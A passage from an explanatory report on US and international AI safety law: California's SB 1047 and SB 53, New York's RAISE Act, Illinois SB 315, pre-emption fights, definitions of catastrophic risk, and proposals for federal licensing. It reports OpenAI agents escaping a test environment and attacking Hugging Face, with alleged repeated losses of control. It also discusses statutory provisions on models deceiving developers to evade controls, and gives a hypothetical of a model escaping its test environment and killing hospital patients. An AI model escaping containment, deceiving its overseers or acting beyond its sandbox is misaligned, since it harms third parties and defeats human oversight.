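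Wiener softened the bill in August 2024, partly in response to criticism from Anthropic. He dropped a proposed state agency but kept the board, and removed criminal penalties for false statements to the state. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. He also limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before a model had done harm. Anthropic then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it still found parts of it "concerning or ambiguous", as West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports.

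These concessions won over few opponents. OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley still opposed the bill, according to Gluck (2024) in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. Elon Musk supported it, but Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House of Representatives, warned that it would hurt innovation. Wiener replied that the spending thresholds would exempt most start-ups. The State Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024).

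Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill put strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act alone.

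Newsom's objection about evidence was the most reasonable of the three, since tests of dangerous capabilities were still immature in 2024. His objections about model size and setting were weaker. Small models may be dangerous too, but that is a reason to add rules for them, not to exempt large ones. The setting in which a company uses a model matters a great deal for discrimination or privacy, but much less for the risk that someone will use a general-purpose chatbot to make a pathogen. Newsom also pointed to the national security guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing. Within nine months, the Trump administration had renamed the institute and changed its purpose.

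### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group of academics and policy experts. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly criticised SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. The group published its report in June 2025 and recommended that the state focus on transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener then reworked SB 53 to follow some of this advice. The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

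| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations and over $100m in training costs | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500m in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Protocol required before training, with reasonable measures to prevent critical harm | Published framework of the company's own design, which it must follow |
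| Release | No release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Public report on each new model |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who report to the attorney general or Labor Commissioner | Protection for employees who work on safety risks, but not contractors; anonymous channel inside large companies |
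| Audits | Independent auditor | None; companies describe how they use outside evaluators |
| Shutdown | Ability to shut down the whole model | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, 30% for repeat offences | $1m per violation |

SB 53's main innovation is to make a company's own policy, called its framework, binding. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, lets the attorney general seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its framework or makes a misleading statement about following it. The framework must explain how the company sets danger thresholds, chooses safeguards, protects its model weights and manages risks from models that it uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from those internal models.

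SB 53 lets developers decide how strict their frameworks are. A developer may weaken its own rules as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic, which supported the bill, had told the Assembly that without it companies might cut back their safety programmes to compete. The law did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its own pledge to pause five months after Newsom signed the bill.

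Like SB 53, SB 1047 would mostly have required developers to have a policy, publish it and follow it, as Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. But the most demanding parts of SB 1047 went further. A developer could have violated that bill by following a bad policy, while SB 53 doesn't penalize a developer for following the same policy as long as it discloses everything the law requires.

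Opponents obtained further concessions while SB 53 was before the legislature. According to the Assembly committee, these included removing independent audits that would have started in 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is far below the European Union's. Under SB 1047, a first offence involving a model whose training compute cost $100 million could have brought a $10 million penalty.

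When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he criticized it for covering only the most expensive models, but SB 53 uses the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test, so it covers fewer developers. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to this narrow coverage, citing DeepSeek, a fairly small Chinese company with a powerful model. Newsom's own experts had also warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, but he signed the bill. SB 53's lighter requirements and the industry's milder reaction seem to explain his change of mind better than the reasons he gave for the veto.

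### New York, Illinois and the return of audits

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. New York's RAISE Act, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores, was already well advanced. Like SB 53, the version that the legislature passed in 2025 required a safety framework and incident reports, but it gave developers only 72 hours to report and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments applied the law to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and provided for an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, but kept the 72-hour deadline. The law takes effect on 1 January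 2027.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, sponsored by Representative Daniel Didech. It was the first law in the country to require third-party safety audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), and the audits will be annual from 2028. A congressional office was already listing Illinois among the states with frontier safety laws in early June, so the bill can't have originated as a response to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July.

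Audits address the main weakness of SB 53, which leaves the state largely dependent on what companies say about themselves. An auditor with access to internal records can check whether a company ran the tests it promised in its framework and acted on the results. But a company with a lax framework can pass an audit by complying with it, and the value of an audit also depends heavily on who the auditors are and who pays them. Wiener predicted in February 2026 that audit provisions might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). California passed laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, that September, while Newsom was still in office.

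### SB 53 in its first year

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well SB 53 is working. In February 2026 the state had not yet opened its official system for incident reports, and developers had to use the contact details on the Office of Emergency Services' website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the first of the office's required annual anonymised summaries is not due until January 2027, so the public cannot yet know how many incidents companies have reported.

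The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in the law. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The attack began in a test and apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue it had nothing to report. An earlier version of the bill might have covered the attack, because requiring actual harm in some categories was one of the concessions made in 2025.

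In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI's own agents had just done something similar.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta says OpenAI lost control of its agents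 at least 80 times during testing. He opened an investigation in September and accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted letters, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

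Bonta had good reasons to rely on the older laws. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, whereas he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California's unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could still play a part in the case. But the state could have brought its most serious action against a frontier developer even if SB 53 had never passed. The 2025 law may matter more as a source of evidence, if the frameworks and reports it requires show what a company knew.

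### The fight over pre-emption

A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, promised to try again and called a patchwork of state standards "cataclysmic" (Jacobs, 2025, *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*). An attempt to add similar language to that year's defence bill also failed.

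President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned. Wiener called it absurd for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing too.

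Federal agencies have had little visible effect on the frontier safety laws. The Federal Communications Commission suggested in September 2025 that it might use its own powers to override state AI laws, and Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected in December. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. xAI has separately sued over a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*). Neither law deals with catastrophic risk, but a ruling that compulsory disclosure violates a company's constitutional rights could threaten SB 53, which consists mostly of disclosure requirements.

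In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would pre-empt, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models but not on their use. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal requirements, which state attorneys general could still enforce. The draft borrowed much from SB 53, including its revenue threshold. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would turn the current floor on state legislation into a ceiling.

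By late November Trahan was rewriting a later bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would displace only less strict state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats had just won six more governorships and majorities in both houses of the Congress that meets in January. A bill that displaces stricter state laws will have trouble passing that Congress, and one that protects them would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In early December 2026 the state laws therefore remained in force or due to take effect as scheduled.

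These laws do not yet create much of the compliance cost that supporters of pre-emption reasonably fear from 50 different state laws. Only three states have them, they resemble one another, and they apply to a handful of very large companies. SB 53 also tries to limit duplication by barring Californian cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk, and by allowing the state to let developers meet an equally strict federal standard for incident reports instead of its own. The case for pre-emption will become stronger if states start to require different tests or audits of the same model.

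### Whether the defeat of 2024 helped

On the day of the veto, three groups that had backed SB 1047, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, said in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that the bill had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement, and promised that the work would continue. Two of the three later sponsored SB 53. The veto also led to the expert report that gave Newsom a reason to sign SB 53, and Anthropic said that lessons from SB 1047 had informed its support. OpenAI and Meta responded mildly to SB 53, which they might have fought harder if they had not seen the stricter SB 1047.

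Leicht drew the opposite lesson in December 2024. He thought that the opponents of SB 1047 had got to know one another, learned which arguments worked, and would regroup as soon as anyone proposed another safety bill. They did regroup, and they got the audits removed from SB 53 and the penalties reduced, but they did not stop that bill or the ones in New York and Illinois. Leicht seems to have overestimated their ability to block legislation. He also expected the next attempt to face a more effective opposition, but by then several large developers had decided that they could accept a law.

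The defeat was probably not the main reason they changed their minds. By 2025 the leading developers already published safety policies, had promised at Seoul to keep doing so, and faced similar duties in Europe. SB 53 therefore required little that was new to them, and this would have been true even without SB 1047. The failed bill probably made the compromise in California easier and faster to reach. It also helped set the terms, under which legislators gave up the duties that would have constrained companies most. Illinois has since brought back audits, but neither California nor New York has revived the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

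## Catastrophic risk in statutes and official texts

At Bletchley in November 2023, governments used the word "catastrophic" once and did not explain it. By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had frontier safety laws that defined catastrophic risk in almost the same words, with thresholds of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Between those dates, heads of government largely stopped using the word "safety" in their statements about AI.

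### What each text counts

California's definition came first, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces it. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on that scale in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
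- with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in a similar form, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful military operation would not count even if a model contributed to many deaths.

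The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies all of this, including the exclusions. So does the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Alex Bores introduced to bring the RAISE Act closer to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the same thresholds for the final New York law. In their opening findings, California's legislators named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as concerns, whereas the New York bill has nearly the same sentence without the examples.

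Biden's 2023 executive order, as printed in the Federal Register, defined a type of model but did not specify an amount of harm. A "dual-use foundation model" had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts obtain weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyber operations, and evading human control through deception.

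The EU's AI Act uses the term systemic risk, which Article 3 ties to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the European market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, gives developers and users guidance on a wide range of dangers, including people losing control of AI.

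| Text | Harms that count | Number of deaths or dollars | Loss of control | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic" harm, with particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation | None | Yes, as "issues of control" | Nobody |
| US order 14110, 2023 | Serious risks to security, the economy or public health | None | Yes, through deception or obfuscation | Developers of the largest models, until January 2025 |
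| EU AI Act, 2024 | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | None | In the Commission's list of dangers | Developers of models with systemic risk |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315, 2025–26 | Death, serious injury, and damage to or loss of property | More than 50 people or more than $1bn | Yes, as one of three routes to harm | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, mostly those with revenue above $500m |
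| China's framework, 2024 and 2025 | A wide range, from flawed systems to misuse | None | Yes | Nobody |

The state figures changed during drafting. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reports that the original RAISE bill set it at 100 or more and called the result "critical harm". California halved its figure in the summer of 2025, which extended the bill to smaller disasters while opponents were weakening its enforcement.

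### One attack under the different definitions

Suppose that in early 2027 a company is testing a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. With nobody supervising it, the model gets out of its test environment and disables the computers of a group of hospitals. Forty patients die, and the damage comes to $300 million.

Both figures are below the thresholds in the state laws. But the definition concerns the risk before an incident, so an attorney general could argue that a model able to cause 40 deaths posed a foreseeable risk of causing more than 50, and that the company's safety framework should have dealt with it. The company would probably answer that nobody could have foreseen such an attack. The duty to report is much clearer, because a loss of control that causes even one death or injury is a "critical safety incident" in all three states. Illinois gives the developer 72 hours to report,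 starting when it has good reason to believe such an incident has occurred.

If the model instead attacked six hospitals over a month and ten patients died at each, the 60 deaths would exceed the threshold only if the attacks counted as a single incident. The laws do not define "single incident", so a court would have to decide.

The definitions differ most if a criminal gang directs the attack. Suppose the gang tells the model what to do at each step and 60 patients die at once. The model has not helped with a weapon of mass destruction, and it has acted under human supervision. It has not escaped its user's control, although a prosecutor might argue that the gang got around the developer's controls. Even an attack that killed more people could therefore fall outside the states' definition of catastrophic risk. Legislators may have wanted to leave crimes committed with an AI tool to ordinary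 criminal law, but they did not apply that reasoning to weapons of mass destruction, where expert help from a model counts whoever is in charge.

Both versions of the attack would have involved a model covered by Biden's order, which defined covered models by what they could do. The European definition has no exception for attacks that people direct, and a single death is enough for a "serious incident" under the AI Act. The company in the first version could still argue, as lawyers have about the attack on Hugging Face, that the Act does not apply to a model in testing. Both versions fit the concerns in the Bletchley Declaration and the Chinese framework, but neither document would require anyone to respond.

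The European definition is also broader because it covers harm to society. If a model flooded an election with convincing fake videos and nobody was hurt, that could count as systemic risk. In California, it would count as catastrophic risk only if property damage passed $1 billion and the model had acted in one of the three listed ways.

### What depends on a definition

In California, a large developer's safety framework and the risk assessments it must summarise need to cover only dangers that meet the definition of catastrophic risk. How the states treat cyberattacks directed by people could therefore matter a good deal in practice.

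The state definition does not mention AI that speeds up the development of more capable AI, often called recursive self-improvement, although OpenAI's framework covers it. A developer has to consider recursive self-improvement only so far as it could lead to one of the three listed kinds of conduct, such as a model evading control. The laws do require developers to address models that get around oversight during internal use, which covers part of the same concern.

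From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The requirement does not cover "catastrophic risk", so the figures of 50 people and $1 billion in that definition will probably stay until a legislator proposes changing them.

Definitions also spread because a drafter can copy one that negotiators have already accepted. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing a core template. Drafters copied from the texts of 2023 too. The Bletchley signatories wrote of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and recital 110 of the AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, repeats that phrase. The NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the US Department of Commerce,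 used the definition from Biden's order in its own report on models whose weights anyone can download.

The European borrowing from the Bletchley Declaration is the best evidence here that the wording of a non-binding declaration had some legal effect. The effect is modest, since a recital helps courts and officials interpret a law but creates no duty. Biden's definition is a reason not to make too much of such borrowing. It was more detailed than anything in the declaration, but it lost its legal force when Trump rescinded the order.

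### The retreat of 2025

France hosted the third international summit in Paris in February 2025, called it the AI Action Summit and gave much of the programme to investment. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describes the summit's statement as vague, with no firm commitments and only a passing mention of Bletchley's aims. *The Times* reported that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, the environment and the United Nations. Companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city because the main programme had no place for them. Ó hÉigeartaigh admits that he, like many others who work on AI safety, had underestimated how quickly political priorities were changing.

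Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. He argued that restricting AI would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations", according to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), an article for *Lawfare*. The United States refused to sign the summit's statement, and observers suspected that the statement's language on diversity and inclusion was part of the reason. Britain also refused, but complained that the text was unclear about global governance and did not adequately address national security. The two refusals are poor evidence of a shared position, since Britain objected partly because the statement did too little.

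The leaders of the G7, a group of large democratic economies, changed their language in a similar way. Their 2023 code of conduct for AI developers called for tests for biological threats and for models that copy themselves. Kraus found that the word "safety" did not appear in the leaders' June 2025 Statement on AI for Prosperity, whereas the Bletchley Declaration used it about a dozen times. The 2025 statement's main concerns were the strain on power grids and people being left out of the technological revolution.

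A count of one word in one document is weak evidence, particularly when the document is about prosperity. Kraus strengthens the case with other examples. NATO's 2024 AI strategy had a section on misuse, but a year later the alliance published a plan to adopt new technology within 24 months and accept some "acquisition and procedural risks". AI companies also let a pledge to protect elections expire at the end of 2024, and the next Munich Security Conference made no effort to replace it.

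Kraus gives the Trump administration much of the responsibility but not all of it. France had started planning its summit, and had turned against European rules for general-purpose models, well before Trump won the 2024 election. About 18 months before it turned against those rules, France had proposed extending the AI Act to such models. In the meantime, Mistral had emerged in France as a promising developer. Cédric O, a former minister and one of Mistral's founders, warned that the Act could kill the company.

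Some Republicans had also come to treat "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025 Ted Cruz accused a non-profit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched Biden-era censorship. This helps explain why the British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names that year, although they continued to test for dangerous capabilities. Peter Kyle, the minister who renamed the British institute, said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". The name change made his view of the danger seem to have changed more than it had.

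In 2025, Governor Newsom of California signed SB 53 and Governor Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act. These laws gave the United States its first legal definitions of catastrophic risk from AI, while national leaders were dropping the subject from their joint statements. The San Francisco legislator who introduced SB 53 had less reason to worry about offending the federal government than a government hosting a summit did.

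### Control and "Super Intelligence" in 2026

Federal language partly returned to the earlier concerns in June 2026. Three days after signing order 14409, which was mainly about security, Trump issued a national security memorandum requiring that AI systems adopted by defence and intelligence agencies be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. The requirement applies to systems the government uses, so it puts no general duty on developers.

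Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress later that year. The draft uses the same figures as SB 53, 50 people and $1 billion, and requires that the danger come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The government could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if such a danger was foreseeable and near. SB 53 uses the figures to help define what a company must plan for, and the draft would also use them to limit when the government could intervene. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed has caused harm on that scale. A threshold low enough to be useful for planning could therefore be rather high for stopping a model, depending on how readily a judge accepted a forecast of harm.

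Trump brought another term from the safety debate into government when he chose "Super Intelligence" as the official name for AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* used the word for minds that greatly exceed human abilities, and much of the book was about how people might lose control of them. Trump applied the term to the whole field, including far less capable systems. On 4 October 2026 he announced a Super Intelligence Force to keep America in the lead in a technology that, he wrote, many people consider "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet".

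The News International's *'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that he continued to resist strict regulation and that the new force would coordinate federal work with companies, consumers and operators of critical infrastructure. Neither the force nor the new name required developers to keep their models under control. A company would have had the same obligations whether it called its products AI or Super Intelligence, and the most specific obligations in the United States came from the states.

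## Federal licensing in the United States

The state laws let developers decide whether to release a model. In 2023 the head of OpenAI, a group of researchers and two US senators proposed a federal licence, which would have given that decision to the government. Congress never voted on a licence. The Biden administration instead required developers to report on their largest training runs, a requirement that lasted less than fifteen months. By late 2026 Congress was again discussing giving the federal government power to stop a dangerous model, but the leading bills would allow this only in an emergency.

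### The proposals of 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write, Altman proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who also testified, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI.

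In July, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and more than 20 co-authors published the paper "Frontier AI Regulation". Several worked at AI companies, including Jade Leung, then at OpenAI and later a senior figure at the British institute. "Frontier AI Regulation" argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that copies spread quickly. It called for safety standards and a duty to register and report, which a regulator could enforce by fining companies that broke the rules or by requiring a licence. The paper treated licensing as an option for the riskiest activities and did not work out a full scheme.

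Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the subcommittee that had heard Altman. In September 2023 they released a one-page framework proposing an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as face recognition. Developers would have to manage risks, test models before release, control their data and report incidents. The body could audit applicants.

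Together, the three proposals suggest how a licence might have worked. A company planning a training run above the threshold would register it and show the agency how it would protect the weights and test for dangerous abilities. The agency would then license the training. After training, the company would submit test results and an outside audit, and ask for permission to release the model. The agency could attach conditions and withdraw the licence if the company broke them or new dangers emerged. Licensing only releases would have been simpler, but it would not have covered incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test.

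### Objections and replies

Many critics thought that licences would protect the companies asking for them. Large companies can absorb the cost of an application and have the staff to influence the standards. If an application cost $5 million, it would add 5 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run but double the cost of a $5 million one. Anderljung and his co-authors acknowledged this danger. Supporters replied that a high threshold would exempt small companies, but it would do so only while it stayed above what they could afford to train. As computing gets cheaper, the agency would have to keep raising the threshold, and would exempt models as powerful as the first ones it licensed.

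Jeremy Howard, one of the researchers who had disputed the extinction statement, answered the paper within days in "AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment". He argued that a developer cannot guarantee how people will use a general-purpose model once they have its weights, so a regulator that insisted on such a guarantee would in effect ban open release and leave powerful AI to a few companies and governments. He preferred to regulate uses. In May, OpenAI had said that open-source projects below a high capability threshold should not need licences, but this did not help anyone who wanted to release a frontier model openly. Supporters of licensing could answer that nobody can recall an open model, which makes a check before release more valuable.

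By 2026, open models from abroad had become a larger problem for licensing than open models from America. An American licence could not stop a Chinese developer from putting weights online, and the British institute had found that two Chinese models were only four to seven months behind comparable closed ones. Licensing might still prevent accidents inside American laboratories, and it might delay the spread of the most dangerous abilities, but only by those few months.

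The best objection in 2023 was that nobody had an agreed test of safety. Suppose that one new model in 20 is dangerous, and that a test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models but also wrongly fails 10 per cent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models:

- dangerous models that fail: 50 × 0.9 = 45
- safe models that fail: 950 × 0.1 = 95
- share of failed models that are dangerous: 45 ÷ 140 ≈ 32 per cent

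The agency would hold up about two safe models for each dangerous one and still let five dangerous ones through. That may be acceptable if the danger is mass death, but it would be hard to defend to a company whose model had failed. Blumenthal and Hawley partly avoided the problem by tying the licence to good practices that an inspector can check, such as testing and incident reports. A company could follow all of these practices and still produce a dangerous model. Testing improved over the next three years, but Anthropic's experience with its own thresholds suggests that the results are still often unclear.

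### Biden's reporting requirement

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed the month after the senators published their framework, required no licence. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. One section of the act lets the government demand information from companies about the country's industrial capacity. A person who wilfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year. Biden could therefore compel companies to report without a new act of Congress, but the order gave officials no power to stop a model because of what a report contained.

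The order told the Commerce Department to start collecting reports within 90 days. Companies training or planning to train a model above 10^26 operations had to describe the work, say who owned and held the weights and how they protected them, and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and power. A cluster was covered if it could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, roughly the rated speed of 320,000 Nvidia A100 chips. At full speed, it would reach the model threshold in:

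10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Real training runs are slower, but a company could still go from an empty data centre to a reportable model within a few months. This was a good reason to collect companies' plans as well as their results.

In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the act to obtain information from developers. That September the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports on activities planned for the following six months, but it never completed the rule. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order, and outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of that. While the requirement was in force, officials therefore probably learned more from it about companies' plans than about finished models.

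The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump did so on his first day in office, which ended the government's legal right to the reports. California, New York and Illinois kept the 10^26 threshold in their own laws. The voluntary testing agreements with NIST, which did not depend on the Defense Production Act, also continued.

Some senators kept working on compulsory review. S. 5616 proposed an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing, but the bill expired when the Congress ended in January 2025. Blumenthal and Hawley later introduced a bill to create a compulsory evaluation programme in the Energy Department. In a September 2026 letter urging a vote, they told congressional leaders that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Their bill would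 require developers to take part in testing, which is less than requiring permission from a licensing body but more than any federal law then required.

### OpenAI's change of position

Altman had turned against prior approval by May 2025, when he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring it before companies could release models would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. Two months earlier, OpenAI had asked the Trump administration for relief from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In 2024 the company had opposed California's SB 1047, even though that bill did not require a licence.

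OpenAI had commercial reasons to change its mind, since by 2025 it had strong competitors and released new models frequently. Its audience had also changed from senators alarmed by ChatGPT to an administration hostile to regulation. The reversal weakens the claim that Altman had found a reliable way to shut out competitors, because a company sure of that advantage would probably have kept asking for licensing. It is also consistent with a less flattering explanation, that OpenAI risked little by supporting a licence while one remained unlikely. By August 2026 OpenAI was asking California for stricter monitoring rules, but those would not require companies to get the state's permission before releasing a model.

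### The disclaimer in order 14409

In the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced a model with alarming cyber abilities, the Trump administration briefly considered licensing. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, floated a system like the Food and Drug Administration's for approving medicines. Technology companies and other White House officials objected. Trump planned to sign a cybersecurity order on 21 May with technology executives present, but cancelled at the last minute. In a leaked draft of that order, the government asked for 90 days of access to new models before wider release. It reduced this to up to 30 days in the order Trump signed on 2 June.

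Under Order 14409, the National Security Agency's director uses a classified test to decide, after consulting other officials, whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model" (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). If they do, the developer may offer the government early access, and the two then choose together which trusted partners get the model next. The order has no penalty for refusing, but Levi and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, warn that a company that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts.

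The order also bars interpreting it as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, citing an unnamed source, attributes this clause to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still had influence with the president, and Ryan Baasch, an economic official. Sacks also secured the shorter window and kept the arrangement voluntary when others wanted it compulsory. The clause limits what officials can do under the order, but Congress could still create a licence, and a later president could drop the clause.

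In June 2026, the administration showed that it could stop a model without a licensing law. It imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis and that a legal technology company sued. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider. Developers faced a major drawback of licensing, since the government could withhold permission, but had few of the protections that a licensing statute would normally provide, such as stated grounds for refusal and a way to appeal.

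Trump's Super Intelligence Force, announced that October, did not establish federal licensing, since public accounts of it mention no power to approve or block models.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

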